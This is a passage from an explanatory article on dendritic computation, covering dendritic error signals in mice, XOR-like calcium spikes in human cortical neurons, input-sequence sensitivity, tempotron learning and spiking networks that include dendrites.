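The teaching signal then raises the input from above to +8. The apical voltage becomes 2 and u becomes 5.8. With η = 0.1, a basal synapse whose input fires at a rate of 2 gains 0.1 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.16, while one whose input is silent stays the same. The next time this pattern appears, the basal input will bring the soma closer to 5.8 without the added input from above.

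The rule needs only signals that a synapse could plausibly obtain: its own input, the voltage of its dendrite, and the cell's firing, which back-propagating spikes could signal to it. If the feedback weights roughly match the forward ones and the teaching signal is weak, the weight changes it produces approximate those of backpropagation.

BAC firing is not direct evidence for this model, though, because the model requires the apical dendrite to add a small, graded amount to the soma's voltage, and a calcium spike adds a large, sudden one. A 2017 model by Jordan Guerguiev, Timothy Lillicrap and Blake Richards fits better in this respect. It uses long-lasting voltage plateaus in the apical dendrite and compares those that occur with and without a teaching signal. That comparison requires two separate phases, which Sacramento's model does not need.

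### Looking for errors in the dendrites of mice

To find out whether a dendrite carries its cell's error, an experimenter has to know how that cell affects the animal's performance, which is normally unknown. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (2025), Francioni, Tang and colleagues set this effect themselves. They chose two groups of four or five layer 5 cells in a mouse's cortex and used their activity to rotate a striped pattern. More activity in the first group turned the pattern towards an angle that earned a reward, and more activity in the second turned it away. Six mice learned the task.

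The team used a fluorescent calcium sensor to compare activity in each cell's upper apical dendrite with activity near its soma. In all six mice, dendritic signals were relatively strong in the first group when the error was shrinking and in the second group when it was growing. If every cell had received the same error signal, the dendrites of both groups should have responded alike.

MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* reports that many neuroscientists had doubted that a brain could deliver such individual signals. Unlike the signals in backpropagation, these followed changes in the error rather than its size.

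Activating layer 1 interneurons that inhibit the tuft abolished the signals and disrupted learning. The inhibition also made calcium events in the cells less frequent, so reduced activity may explain part of the learning deficit. Francioni and colleagues leave open whether the dendritic signals cause synapses to change or only help the cells respond from moment to moment.

Another experiment complicates the idea that the tuft simply receives errors. In *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026) trained mice to lick one of two spouts and then moved the spouts, so the mice often aimed at the right-hand spout but hit the left one. The mice made a corrected lick after 54% of these misses. Strong tuft activity followed only the misses that the mice corrected, although the error was the same in the others.

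This activity peaked about 200 milliseconds after the second lick made contact, too late to have caused the correction. It could be a teaching signal that combines the error with the action that fixed it. But the team didn't interfere with the dendrites, so it is unknown whether the mice needed this activity to learn.

### Different learning rules at the two ends

In 2025 William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama reported in *Science* that synapses on the apical and basal dendrites of the same cells follow different rules as a mouse learns. Over two weeks, mice learned to press a lever when they heard a tone. The team tracked individual synapses on pyramidal cells in the motor cortex with two fluorescent sensors, one for glutamate arriving at a synapse and one for calcium in the receiving cell (Dolan 2025, *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds*).

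Apical synapses tended to strengthen if they were active at the same time as their neighbours, while basal synapses tended to strengthen if they were active when the cell fired. When the team suppressed firing in some cells, the basal synapses stopped strengthening but the apical ones did not.

The two-layer model could use the apical rule, which strengthens inputs that are active together on the same stretch of dendrite, where they can amplify one another. The apical rule gives less support to Sacramento's model, because the result doesn't show that apical synapses carry an error. The basal rule matches part of that model's learning rule, the product of the input's activity and the cell's firing, but it doesn't show the subtraction that turns this product into a correction.

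These cells were in layers 2 and 3, so layer 5 cells may behave differently. *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity* (Godenzini, Shai and Palmer, 2022) also reports a difference between the two ends of layer 2/3 cells, this time in the auditory cortex. After mice learned to fear a sound, the calcium response to it grew in tuft dendrites but not in basal dendrites.

### Relearning a difficult rule

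Researchers at Humboldt University in Berlin tested whether mice need their tuft dendrites to switch between tasks. They described the experiments in a preprint, Maristany de las Casas, Killmann and colleagues (2025), *Tuft dendrites in frontal motor cortex enable flexible learning*, and the university announced the study the following July in Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin (2026), *Mechanism for flexible thinking and learning identified in the brain*. Under the harder rule, a puff of air touched the mouse's left or right whiskers, and the mouse had to wait a second before licking on the same side. Under the easier rule, the left side was always correct. The mice learned the harder rule, switched to the easier one, and then switched back.

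Ten mice went through these switches twice, once normally and once with light activating interneurons in the frontal motor cortex that inhibit the tufts. This activation took place during the three seconds in which the mouse found out whether it had earned a reward. The light made no difference when the mice switched to the easier rule. When they returned to the harder one, it made them relearn much more slowly, and the effect lasted into the next day, without any light. Once mice knew the harder rule, activating the interneurons just before they responded did not affect their performance.

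In another experiment, the team activated the same interneurons with a drug. Calcium activity in the shafts of the tuft dendrites fell by 77%, while the firing rate of layer 5 cells fell by 29%. Bursts fell more than overall firing did, as expected if the interneurons were blocking calcium spikes. The loss of ordinary firing may still have contributed to the slower learning, and a harder task may be more sensitive to any disturbance.

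The experiment only partly supports the idea that dendrites carry error signals. Mistakes after a rule switch changed the synaptic input to the tuft but did not significantly change calcium activity in the dendrites. The interneurons became less active, which may have made it easier for the dendrites to amplify their inputs. So the tuft may control when a cell can learn, without carrying a separate error signal that specifies what to change.

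Neighbouring synapses also had more similar activity under the harder rule, a pattern that disappeared under the easier one. Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin describes this as spines forming clusters that later break up. But the team measured how similar the synapses' activity was, which could change without any synapse growing or moving. It also had only 38 pairs of synapses under the easier rule, compared with 131 under the harder one.

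### Separate neurons for errors

The error may instead come from other neurons. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, propose that some pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 calculate errors, while layer 5 cells carry the network's ordinary activity. Error cells send their signals from one cortical area to another along their own connections, and also to nearby layer 5 cells. Many experiments have found layer 2/3 cells that respond when a stimulus differs from what the animal expected.

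Max and colleagues object to Sacramento's model because its interneurons must copy the activity of pyramidal cells exactly. Real interneurons combine inputs from many cells, so exact copying seems unlikely. In Max and colleagues' simulations, models that construct errors on dendrites also failed to scale beyond two cortical areas, whereas the model with error neurons worked with many.

Their alternative still departs from the point neuron, because every pyramidal cell in it has a soma and two dendritic compartments. A layer 5 cell receives errors in one compartment and ordinary activity in the other, and its synapses also learn from a difference between voltages. The two models differ in where the brain calculates the error, but both use dendrites to keep the error separate from the cell's other input.

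Francioni and colleagues' results therefore don't decide between the models, because an error signal in an apical dendrite could have arisen there or come from an error cell. Recording from the cells that connect to the tuft would be more informative. If Max and colleagues are right, some layer 2/3 cells should fire in proportion to the errors of particular layer 5 cells, and silencing those layer 2/3 cells should remove the error signal from the layer 5 cells' dendrites. In Sacramento's model, the incoming fibres carry only ordinary activity, and the error first appears when excitation and inhibition meet in the dendrite.

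## Human cells that respond to either input but not to both

Nearly all of these experiments used rats or mice. In 2020, Albert Gidon, Matthew Larkum and colleagues described a new kind of dendritic spike in human cortex, in the *Science* paper *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*. The spike they recorded gets smaller as the input gets stronger. The paper became known mainly for the claim that one dendrite can compute XOR, which no single linear threshold unit can do. The team based that claim on a model built from the recordings.

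### A calcium spike that shrinks

The team wanted to know how human dendrites compensate for their length. Larkum explained in Live Science's *Unique Brain Signal Just Discovered. And It Might Make Us 'Human'* that human neurons are about twice as long as those of mice, so the same synaptic input should have much less effect on the soma unless the dendrites also differ electrically.

The tissue came from patients who had cortex removed to treat epilepsy or tumours. Larkum told Gizmodo Australia that epilepsy operations supplied enough cortex to work with, and that the tumour samples let the team check that its findings weren't peculiar to epilepsy. The cells survive only about two days outside the body, so the researchers sometimes recorded for 24 hours without a break.

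Researchers recorded from human pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3, at the soma and the apical dendrite of the same cell. When they injected enough current into the dendrite, it produced a rapid train of spikes, some without an output spike at the soma. The spikes were as brief as sodium spikes, yet blocking the flow of sodium did not stop them and blocking calcium did. The calcium spikes previously known from rodent pyramidal cells last far longer.

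An ordinary spike is all-or-none, so it is about the same size whether the stimulus barely reaches threshold or goes well above it. The dendritic spikes in these human cells, however, were largest when the current just reached threshold, and they shrank as it rose further. "Suddenly, we stimulate more and we get less," Gidon said in Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons* (2020).

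### Why a rise and a fall are enough

The two-branch cell could not compute XOR with excitatory inputs alone, because its branches' responses only rose with more excitation. A response that rises and then falls avoids this problem. Suppose inputs X and Y each add 1 unit of excitation to the same dendrite, which counts as "on" when its response reaches 5 mV. The numbers below are invented, and the first two branches are included for comparison.

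| Inputs on | Total input | Branch that amplifies | Branch that saturates | Branch that rises, then falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 mV | 0 mV | 0 mV |
| X | 1 | 2 mV | 10 mV | 10 mV |
| Y | 1 | 2 mV | 10 mV | 10 mV |
| X and Y | 2 | 10 mV | 12 mV | 2 mV |

The amplifying branch computes AND, the saturating branch computes OR, and the third branch computes XOR. Changing the 5 mV cut-off can't make either of the first two compute XOR, because both respond at least as strongly to two inputs as to one.

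The responses in the third column don't require a dendrite, though, because a point neuron whose output fell again at high totals would also compute XOR. X and Y add up as usual, and only the function that the dendrite applies to the total is unusual. The proof that a threshold unit can't compute XOR still holds, because it applies only to units whose output stays on once the total has passed the threshold. The human result therefore challenges the usual choice of f, whereas the rat experiments on single branches challenged the weighted sum itself by showing that the position of the inputs matters.

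It also gives a network designer little that is new, because the XOR network described earlier produces the same rise and fall by subtracting the output of an AND unit from that of an OR unit.

The dendrite can't distinguish X and Y together from X alone at twice the strength, so the computation works only if each input stays within a fairly narrow range. A dendrite whose response has a single hump also can't compute the parity of three inputs. It can respond when exactly one of three equal inputs is on, but parity also requires a response when all three are on, and no choice of weights achieves both.

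### From the recorded curve to the logic gate

In a commentary on the work, *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, Fişek and Häusser (2020) write that such dendrites could compute XOR "in principle". The original team had measured how spikes changed with current injected through a pipette, then built a model with the same behaviour and gave it two groups of excitatory synapses. The simulated apical dendrite produced a calcium spike when either group was active alone, but not when both were active.

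*Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) summarises what each part of the cell computes in the model. The apical dendrite computes XOR. The basal and tuft dendrites compute AND, because their NMDA spikes need several inputs at once. The soma computes something like OR, firing when one or more of its inputs reach threshold. In this account, XOR describes the voltage of one dendrite, and the cell's output need not follow the same pattern.

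A later paper that reuses the model's calcium current, Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, gives the equation for the shrinking. With the numbers filled in, it is:

K = e^(−(v + 36) / 11.7)

Here v is the dendrite's voltage in millivolts when the spike starts, −36 mV is the threshold, and K scales the current that produces the spike. K is 1 at the threshold and halves for about every 8 mV above it.

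This curve allows a rough estimate of the effect's size. The model dendrite rests at −75 mV. Suppose steady input from X alone holds it at −32 mV, where K is 0.71. If Y is equally strong, the two together hold the dendrite at about −20 mV, where K is 0.26. The voltage doesn't reach the +11 mV that simple addition would give, because the driving force of the inputs shrinks as the dendrite depolarizes. The spike current falls by almost two thirds but doesn't disappear, so whether this counts as XOR depends on the chosen cut-off.

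The steady depolarisation underneath the spike also increases when both inputs are on, and some of that increase spreads towards the soma. The cell therefore doesn't necessarily fire less when the dendritic spike is smaller.

Some later reviews state the result more strongly than the evidence allows. Stingl, Draguhn and Both (2024), in *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?*, write that calcium spikes in human cells "do actually reproduce the logical XOR operation". To show that, researchers would have to activate two groups of synapses on a real human dendrite, separately and together, and find that activating both produces a weaker response than activating either group alone.

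### How far the recordings reach

A pipette delivers current at one point, whereas synapses are spread along the branches and lower the membrane's resistance when they open. The slices had also lost most of their normal input. Larkum, quoted by the neuroscience centre ECN Berlin, said that researchers still lacked information about how these dendrites operate "when the whole brain is active". Nobody has shown that a living brain uses these dendrites to compute XOR.

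Human tissue is also scarce, so researchers record from few cells and find it hard to allow for differences between patients. Fişek and Häusser list disease, age, medication and brain area among the factors that could affect the results. They also point out that Lou Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues, who made the first recordings from human layer 5 dendrites, found them less excitable than those of rats. Gidon and colleagues found the opposite in layers 2 and 3. Either the two types of human cell differ or some of the disagreement comes from the samples and methods.

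Later work hasn't settled how unusual the human cells are. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, a review, contrasts the brief calcium spikes found in human cells with Gooch and colleagues' finding that human and rodent dendrites combine strong inputs in much the same way. It also cites evidence that basal dendrites produce NMDA spikes less readily in human cells than in mouse cells, probably because human dendrites are thicker. That could weaken the AND gates in the 2020 model, which depend on NMDA spikes.

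Larkum, of the original team, told Live Science that it was too early to say whether the spike was unique to humans and that researchers might have overlooked it in rodents. Fişek and Häusser note that it resembles calcium spikes in the rodent cerebellum and dendritic spikes in rodent layer 2/3 cells, though with some clear differences.

Panayiota Poirazi, who helped build the 2020 model, already knew that two dendrites together could compute XOR. She told Quanta Magazine that the single-dendrite mechanism gave the cell another degree of flexibility, but asked why a neuron that could already compute XOR would need more complicated parts. One possible advantage is that a single dendrite doesn't need the separate inhibition on each branch that the two-branch solution requires.

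### Inputs that keep arriving

The curve in the 2020 model relates spike size to input strength. Real synaptic input also varies from moment to moment, and Li and colleagues tested whether the XOR pattern would persist under that variation. They simulated three human layer 2/3 cells of different shapes, with the calcium current from the 2020 model in the dendrites and ordinary sodium and potassium channels in the soma.

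Two groups of excitatory synapses, X and Y, contacted the same part of the cell. In one condition, every synapse received its own random train of spikes for the last 900 milliseconds of a one-second simulation. In the other, all the synapses in a group fired once, at the same instant. The output counted as XOR if X or Y alone produced spikes and both together produced none.

With random trains, the pattern appeared in both apical and basal dendrites. It made little difference whether the synapses were on one branch or scattered over several, or which type of glutamate receptor they had. The team repeated three of the arrangements 20 times at each of two input rates, with new random trains each time, and got the full pattern in 18 to 20 of the 20 runs. When the synapses fired together, the pattern did not appear in any arrangement.

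Li and colleagues attribute the silence to depolarisation block, in which strong excitation holds the voltage so high that a cell can't produce separate spikes. In one example, each group had 15 synapses that fired 20 times a second on average, so each group delivered an input about every 3 milliseconds. The current through NMDA receptors takes tens of milliseconds to fade, so the effects of successive inputs overlapped. The dendrite still produced large calcium spikes with one group active, but with both active it stayed so depolarised that each new spike started from a high voltage, where K is small. A single synchronised volley can't keep the dendrite depolarised in this way, because the voltage soon falls back to rest.

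The block also reached the soma. The sustained voltage in the dendrites spread there and held the soma at a voltage where its sodium channels could no longer generate spikes, so the whole cell stopped firing. The 2020 model gave the soma a different role, more like that of an OR gate.

The number of synapses needed depended on how often each one received spikes. With 140 active synapses, the soma kept firing when each synapse received 10 spikes per second but stopped firing at 40. Li and colleagues describe 40 per second as strong sustained input, well above typical background activity.

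According to their title, XOR requires "temporally activated" input, which here means input spread over time. In a brain, "both inputs on" would therefore mean that two streams of input overlap for hundreds of milliseconds. The simulated human cell would compare such streams, but it could not compute XOR on two brief volleys. Most dendritic spikes instead favour inputs that arrive together, and Stingl and colleagues describe neurons with such spikes as coincidence detectors.

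However, the simulations don't fully separate timing from the amount of input. At 10 spikes per second, each synapse fired about nine times during the random trains but only once in the synchronised condition. The comparison is fairest at one spike per second, where each synapse fired about once on average. The XOR pattern still appeared in the dendrites at that rate, but the tests at the soma used 10 and 40 spikes per second. Repeated synchronised volleys might also keep the dendrite depolarised, in which case the requirement would be lasting input, whether or not the synapses fire together.

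The result at the soma is also less specific to human dendrites than it looks. Many neurons go silent when driven hard enough, and so do standard point-neuron models with realistic sodium and potassium channels. Li and colleagues showed that passive dendrites, without the calcium current, added the voltages from X and Y, but that comparison concerned only the dendrite's voltage. Measuring how much the calcium spikes contribute to silencing the cell would require removing them and recording the soma's firing again.

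The simulations also don't independently confirm the 2020 curve, because they start from it. The result held for three cell shapes, so it doesn't depend on one particular branching pattern, but all three cells had the same channel settings. The model left out inhibitory cells, which could stop excitation from building up enough to cause the block.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation still needs testing in real neurons. They predict that strong, lasting activation of both groups of synapses should keep the dendrite depolarised and suppress separate spikes in the dendrite and soma. An experimenter could test this in a slice of human cortex by stimulating the synapses themselves.

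## Cells that distinguish the order and timing of inputs

In the simulations of human cells, two groups of synapses silenced the cell when their input was sustained, but not when they fired in a single volley. A perceptron can't register such a difference, because its inputs don't include when each synapse fired. If three synapses fire one after another along a branch, the perceptron receives three inputs of 1, whether the sequence runs towards the soma or away from it.

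Real neurons respond differently to the two directions. Part of their sensitivity to timing comes from dendrites, but much of it requires only a membrane that holds charge for a while, which a point neuron can also have.

### Towards the soma or away from it

Wilfrid Rall predicted in 1964 that the cable properties of a dendrite would make a cell sensitive to the order of its inputs. He simulated a dendrite as a chain of passive compartments and activated four regions in turn. The voltage at the soma peaked higher when the sequence began at the far end. A signal from the far end takes longer to arrive, so if it starts first, it reaches the soma at about the same time as signals that start later from nearer regions. In the opposite order, the near signals have begun to fade before the far ones arrive.

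Tiago Branco, Beverley Clark and Michael Häusser tested this in 2010 on layer 2/3 pyramidal cells in slices of rat cortex. They used a laser to release glutamate at a row of spines on a single branch, one spine after another, and changed only the direction. Sequences that ran toward the soma produced a larger response there, by roughly 30% at the best speed, and were more likely to make the cell fire. The best speed was a few micrometres per millisecond, so a sequence lasted a few tens of milliseconds. The difference shrank at higher speeds, where the inputs nearly coincided, and at lower speeds, where each response faded before the next input.

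Rall's passive mechanism explains little of this result, because most of the difference disappeared when the team blocked NMDA receptors. The team's simulation, archived in ModelDB as *Dendritic Discrimination of Temporal Input Sequences (Branco et al. 2010)*, suggests how the receptors produce the difference. The same current causes a larger voltage near the tip of a branch than near the soma, which drains current away. An inward sequence starts near the tip, so it unblocks NMDA receptors early, and later inputs arrive on a branch that is already depolarised. An outward sequence starts near the soma, where the voltage rises least. The simulated branch showed the effect without sodium or calcium channels.

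In another slice study, *Generation of directional selectivity by individual thin dendrites in neocortical pyramidal neurons*, inward sequences produced responses about 1.5 times as large as outward ones. The ratio rose to about 2.1 when the experimenters also applied an inhibitory transmitter to the part of the branch nearer the soma, before each outward sequence and after each inward one. A stimulus moving across an animal's field of view could produce this timing if the branch's excitation and inhibition came from neighbouring regions of the field.

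In these experiments, the researchers used a laser to set the order of the inputs. In a brain, axons that fire in sequence would have to connect to the branch in the same sequence. In *Discriminating neural ensemble patterns through dendritic computations in randomly connected feedforward networks*, Somashekar and Bhalla calculated how often this happens by chance. They found that random wiring is likely to bring three to five related inputs together on a short stretch of dendrite, but extremely unlikely to produce longer sequences in the networks they examined. When they ran a slightly modified version of the 2010 model, five inputs raised the voltage at the soma by about 5 mV and nine by about 10 mV. Chance wiring would therefore supply mostly short sequences, which have weaker effects, and a cell that relied on longer ones would probably have to acquire them by learning.

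According to *Dendritic heterosynaptic plasticity arises from calcium-based input learning*, a passive dendrite always responds most to the inward order unless its synapses change. To detect arbitrary sequences, a cell must also be able to learn to prefer the outward order, and the paper proposes that calcium-driven changes in synaptic strength could allow this.

Electrical responses fade too quickly to link events that are seconds apart, such as the steps of a movement. *Synaptic input sequence discrimination on behavioral timescales mediated by reaction-diffusion chemistry* (Bhalla, 2017) proposed a slower mechanism. Each input starts a chemical wave that spreads along the dendrite and amplifies the next input if that input arrives where the wave has just reached. In detailed simulations based on rat data, model neurons recognised sequences this way, and the chemical signals could change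 the cell's firing by acting on nearby channels. Researchers have recorded the faster electrical effect in real cells, but the chemical mechanism is a prediction from a model.

### A point neuron whose voltage leaks

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is the simplest common model that includes time. It has no dendrites, and a single equation governs its voltage:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I(t)

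Here V is the voltage, V_rest its resting level, I the input current, and R and τ the membrane's resistance and time constant. Input raises the voltage, and the leak pulls it back towards rest. When V reaches a threshold, the model emits a spike and resets V to a lower value.

Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds, the threshold is 15 mV above rest, and each input spike instantly raises the voltage by 5 mV. Between spikes, any rise above rest decays to e^(−t/20) of its initial size after t milliseconds. The table gives the voltage above rest just after each of four input spikes.

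| Spacing of input spikes | After 1st | After 2nd | After 3rd | After 4th | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 5.0 mV | 9.5 mV | 13.6 mV | 17.3 mV | Yes |
| 20 milliseconds | 5.0 mV | 6.8 mV | 7.5 mV | 7.8 mV | No |

At the wider spacing, the voltage would never exceed 7.9 mV, even if the spikes continued forever. A perceptron that only counted spikes would get four in both cases.

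This neuron can also detect the order of its inputs. Suppose input A adds 10 mV, input B adds 5 mV, and they arrive 10 milliseconds apart. If A comes first, 6.1 mV of its effect remains when B arrives, and the peak is 11.1 mV. If B comes first, the peak is 13.0 mV. With a threshold of 12 mV, the cell fires only when B comes first. If the inputs had equal weights, both orders would give the same peak.

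### Learning from spike times

In 2006 Robert Gütig and Haim Sompolinsky introduced the tempotron, an integrate-and-fire neuron that learns to sort patterns of input spikes into two classes. In *Tempotron Learning* (Gütig and Sompolinsky, 2014), the neuron's task is to fire at least once, at any time, for a target pattern and to stay silent for a null pattern.

Rubin, Monasson and Sompolinsky (2010), in *Theory of spike timing based neural classifiers*, write its voltage, before any output spike, as a sum over all the input spikes so far:

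U(t) = Σᵢ wᵢ Σ u(t − tᵢ)

The inner sum covers the times tᵢ at which input i has fired, and u is the brief rise and fall that one spike causes. At each moment, U is a weighted sum, like a perceptron's. The tempotron fires if U reaches the threshold at any moment, so it acts like a set of perceptrons with identical weights, one for each moment, with an OR combining their outputs.

A label that says only "fire" doesn't specify when, so the learning rule has to choose a moment. It chooses t_max, when the voltage was highest. After a mistake, each weight changes by:

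change in wᵢ = ± η Σ u(t_max − tᵢ)

The sign is plus if the neuron should have fired and minus if it should not have fired, and η sets the step size. This is the perceptron rule applied at one moment, with the remaining effect of each input's spikes in place of xᵢ.

In one example, the threshold is 10 mV and the response u jumps to 1, then decays with a time constant of 20 ms. Input A fires at 0 ms and B at 10 ms, each with a weight of 6 mV, and C fires at 30 ms with a weight of 2 mV. The voltage peaks at 9.6 mV just after B fires, so the neuron does not fire for this target pattern. With a step of 1 mV, A's weight rises by 0.6 mV and B's by 1 mV, while C's stays the same because C fired after the peak. When the pattern returns, the voltage peaks at 11.0 mV and the neuron fires.

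Urbanczik and Senn (2009), in *A Gradient Learning Rule for the Tempotron*, showed that the tempotron's original learning rule doesn't always change the weights in a direction that reduces the error. In the model, inputs that arrive after the output spike have no effect. Weakening a synapse may therefore prevent an early unwanted spike but allow a later input to cause another, which makes the error jump. They proposed a rule that uses every moment when the voltage is above the threshold, rather than only the moment when it is highest. In simulations with 100 inputs and 190 patterns, the new rule learned faster and more reliably.

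The original rule would also be awkward for a real synapse, which would have to store the highest voltage so far and its own contribution at that moment. Gütig and Sompolinsky suggested a simpler version, in which each synapse measures how closely its input coincides with high voltage. According to Urbanczik and Senn, a neuron using this version can learn only slightly more than half as many patterns as one using the original rule.

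With the full rule, the tempotron can learn about three random patterns per synapse, compared with two for a perceptron. *Synaptic Learning with Augmented Spikes* (2020) found a capacity of about 2.9 for a related neuron whose input spikes vary in size as well as timing. So adding timing to a point neuron raises its capacity by about half, without any dendrites. These capacities aren't directly comparable with the 2.4 for the branched cell described earlier, because that cell had no negative weights and its inputs had no timing.

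Longer patterns give the tempotron more moments at which it could fire, but its capacity grows very slowly. Rubin and colleagues express the length as K, the duration of the pattern divided by √(τₘτₛ), where τₘ and τₛ are the time constants of the membrane and the synapses. For very large K and many more synapses than K, the capacity grows as:

ln(ln K) / (2 ln 2)

By this formula, adding one pattern per synapse requires raising K to the fourth power. With a fixed number of synapses, the capacity eventually falls as K grows, because too few spikes arrive within each short window to tell the patterns apart.

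The same analysis found that two tempotrons can learn the same set of patterns with almost unrelated weights. But they are likely to agree on a new pattern only if their weights are nearly identical. It would therefore be hard to infer what such a cell had learned from its synaptic strengths.

### Which effects need a dendrite

The tempotron gives every input spike the same time course, scaled by the input's weight. Modellers can extend it by giving each input its own delay, rise and decay, as a linear cable would for signals from different distances. The extended model is still a point neuron, because its inputs do not interact before they are summed.

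| Observation | Simplest unit that reproduces it |
|---|---|
| Clustered spikes fire the cell and scattered ones do not | Leaky integrate-and-fire neuron |
| Inputs of unequal strength give a higher peak in one order | Leaky integrate-and-fire neuron |
| Inputs of equal strength give a higher peak in one order, as expected from adding their separate responses | Point neuron with a different time course for each input |
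| One order causes extra amplification inside a branch | Unit with local interactions, such as a dendrite |

An experimenter can distinguish the last two cases by recording the response to each synapse alone, shifting each recording to when that synapse fires in the sequence, and adding them. If the sums match the measured responses to both orders, the dendrite is only delaying and smoothing its inputs. The area under the voltage curve is another test because, in a linear cell, the order of inputs can change the peak but not the area.

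The sequence sensitivity that Branco, Clark and Häusser found belongs in the last row. It depended on NMDA receptors, and calcium signals inside the branch also differed between the two directions, so the amplification was at least partly local. Rall's prediction belongs in the row above, except for the loss of driving force when inputs overlap.

The two-layer model described earlier can't reproduce either effect because its branches have no memory. In their 2014 review, Brunel and colleagues suggest giving each branch a filter over time, followed by its own nonlinear function. A cell would then be a small tree of units with memory, and a network of point neurons with suitable delays could perform the same computation.

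### What Maass proved about spiking units

Wolfgang Maass showed in 1997 that networks of spiking neurons can compute some functions with far fewer units than conventional networks need. One of his examples is the task of detecting whether any two of n numbers are equal, with each number encoded as the arrival time of one spike. The neuron must fire if two spikes arrive together and stay silent if all of them are at least a set interval apart. If the closest two spikes are separated by less than that interval but don't coincide, either answer is acceptable.

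A single spiking neuron can detect whether any two of its n inputs arrive within a set interval of each other. Every input has the same weight, too small to reach the threshold alone but large enough when two coincide, and each response fades within the interval. Maass proved that a network of sigmoid units that receives the n arrival times as ordinary numerical inputs needs at least about n/2 hidden units for the same task. With biologically reasonable settings for the neuron, he estimated that the network would need hundreds.

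Conversely, a small network of spiking neurons can compute anything that a small sigmoid network can, so spiking units are at least as efficient by this measure, and sometimes much more so.

These results assume simplified responses to each spike and precise timing without noise. They also assume that the inputs already arrive as spike times, which especially suits a question about coincidences. The proofs concern the number of neurons a network needs, not how easily it learns or how much energy it uses. Maass's neuron has no nonlinear dendrites, so its advantage comes from timing alone.

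### Time in artificial networks

Conventional networks can represent order without spikes, most simply by receiving past inputs as extra inputs. A linear threshold unit that receives A and B from both the present and the previous time step can detect "A then B" with a weight of 1 on the earlier A, a weight of 1 on the present B, zero weights on the other two and a bias of −2. The drawback is the number of weights, since a unit with 1,000 inputs and a window of 100 steps needs 100,000. With a long enough window, a deep network can imitate a simulated cortical cell millisecond by millisecond.

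A recurrent network avoids the long list by feeding its state back into itself at the next step. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is a simple recurrent unit. With a time constant of 20 milliseconds and steps of 1 millisecond, it keeps about 95% of its voltage above rest from one step to the next and adds the new input, except when it resets after a spike. Artificial recurrent networks can learn how much of their state to keep, and some can change that amount from step to step.

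Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, use attention. They store a representation of each earlier item, usually with information about its position, and calculate how much each should affect the processing of the current one. An early item can therefore influence the result as much as the latest one, whereas its effect on a leaky voltage would have faded. But standard attention needs more memory and computation as the sequence grows.

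None of these methods requires units that are themselves sensitive to the order of their inputs. Spiking units would need some other advantage, such as lower energy use on chips that compute only when a spike arrives.

### Spiking networks in 2025 and 2026

Spiking networks are harder to train than conventional ones because a spike is a step, which has no useful slope for backpropagation. Designers usually keep the step when they run the network but use the slope of a smooth function when they calculate the weight changes.

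Researchers can also convert a trained conventional network into a spiking one. SpikingBrain, which a Chinese team presented in 2025, includes language models with 7 and 76 billion parameters that performed nearly as well as open Transformer models. But the team started from a conventional model that already worked, so the result doesn't show that spiking units learn better.

In *Dendritic In-Context Learning in a Single-Layer Spiking Neural Network*, Shen, Wu and Chen (2026) trained a spiking network with dendrites from scratch to do in-context learning, which means solving a new task from examples in the input without changing any weights. Each task had a hidden list of d numbers. The network saw 2d examples, each pairing an input x with the answer y found by weighting x with the hidden numbers, and then had to predict y for a new x.

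Their network, DendriCL, has one layer of 384 units, each with a basal compartment, an apical compartment and an integrate-and-fire soma. The apical state u changes after every example:

new u = αu + γ(y − ŷ)Wx

ŷ is the network's prediction, W is a set of weights that stay fixed after training, α controls the leak and γ controls the step size. Apart from the leak, this rule is the perceptron's error correction with a graded error, which Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published in 1960. The apical state gradually comes to represent the hidden numbers while the synapses stay the same.

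The table gives R², the share of the variation in the answers that each network explained. The first column shows results after 10,000 training steps, and the others after 50,000.

| Network | d = 20 | d = 40 | d = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| DendriCL | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Spikformer, a spiking Transformer | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Plain integrate-and-fire network | 0.09 | 0.04 | not reported |

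The Transformer was much better on the smaller problem but failed on the larger ones. At d = 30, two of its six training runs reached about 0.98, one reached 0.32 and three failed, while DendriCL scored about 0.81 with little variation. This Transformer had only about a million parameters, so larger Transformers may not fail. Training time also matters for the plain spiking network, which reached 0.39 at d = 30 after the longer training.

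DendriCL's advantage probably comes from having a suitable learning algorithm built in. On two tasks that the algorithm fits less well, DendriCL did about as well as Spikformer, scoring 0.81 against 0.83 on a classification task and 0.57 against 0.58 on a nonlinear one. Spikes didn't help, since a version of DendriCL without them scored slightly higher, 0.83 at d = 20.

The apical compartment in this network also has little in common with the branches that detect sequences. Its state is a list of 384 numbers, whereas a small patch of real dendrite has one voltage. The correct answer doesn't depend on the order of the examples, so the task doesn't test whether dendrites help a network recognise order.

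Shen and colleagues estimate that DendriCL would use 15.3 nanojoules per task on a brain-inspired chip at d = 20, compared with 79.5 for Spikformer. They didn't run either network on such a chip. They calculated the DendriCL figure by multiplying 414 spikes per item by 41 items and 0.9 picojoules per spike, so it leaves out the multiplications that update the apical state, where the network learns.

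## Copying a cortical neuron with a deep network

The universal approximation theorem does not give the number of point neurons needed to match a real cell. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for an answer by simulating a rat layer 5 pyramidal cell in detail and training networks of different sizes to predict its output. The network that succeeded had seven layers, and people often take this to mean that a single cortical neuron computes as much as a deep network.

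### Predicting each spike

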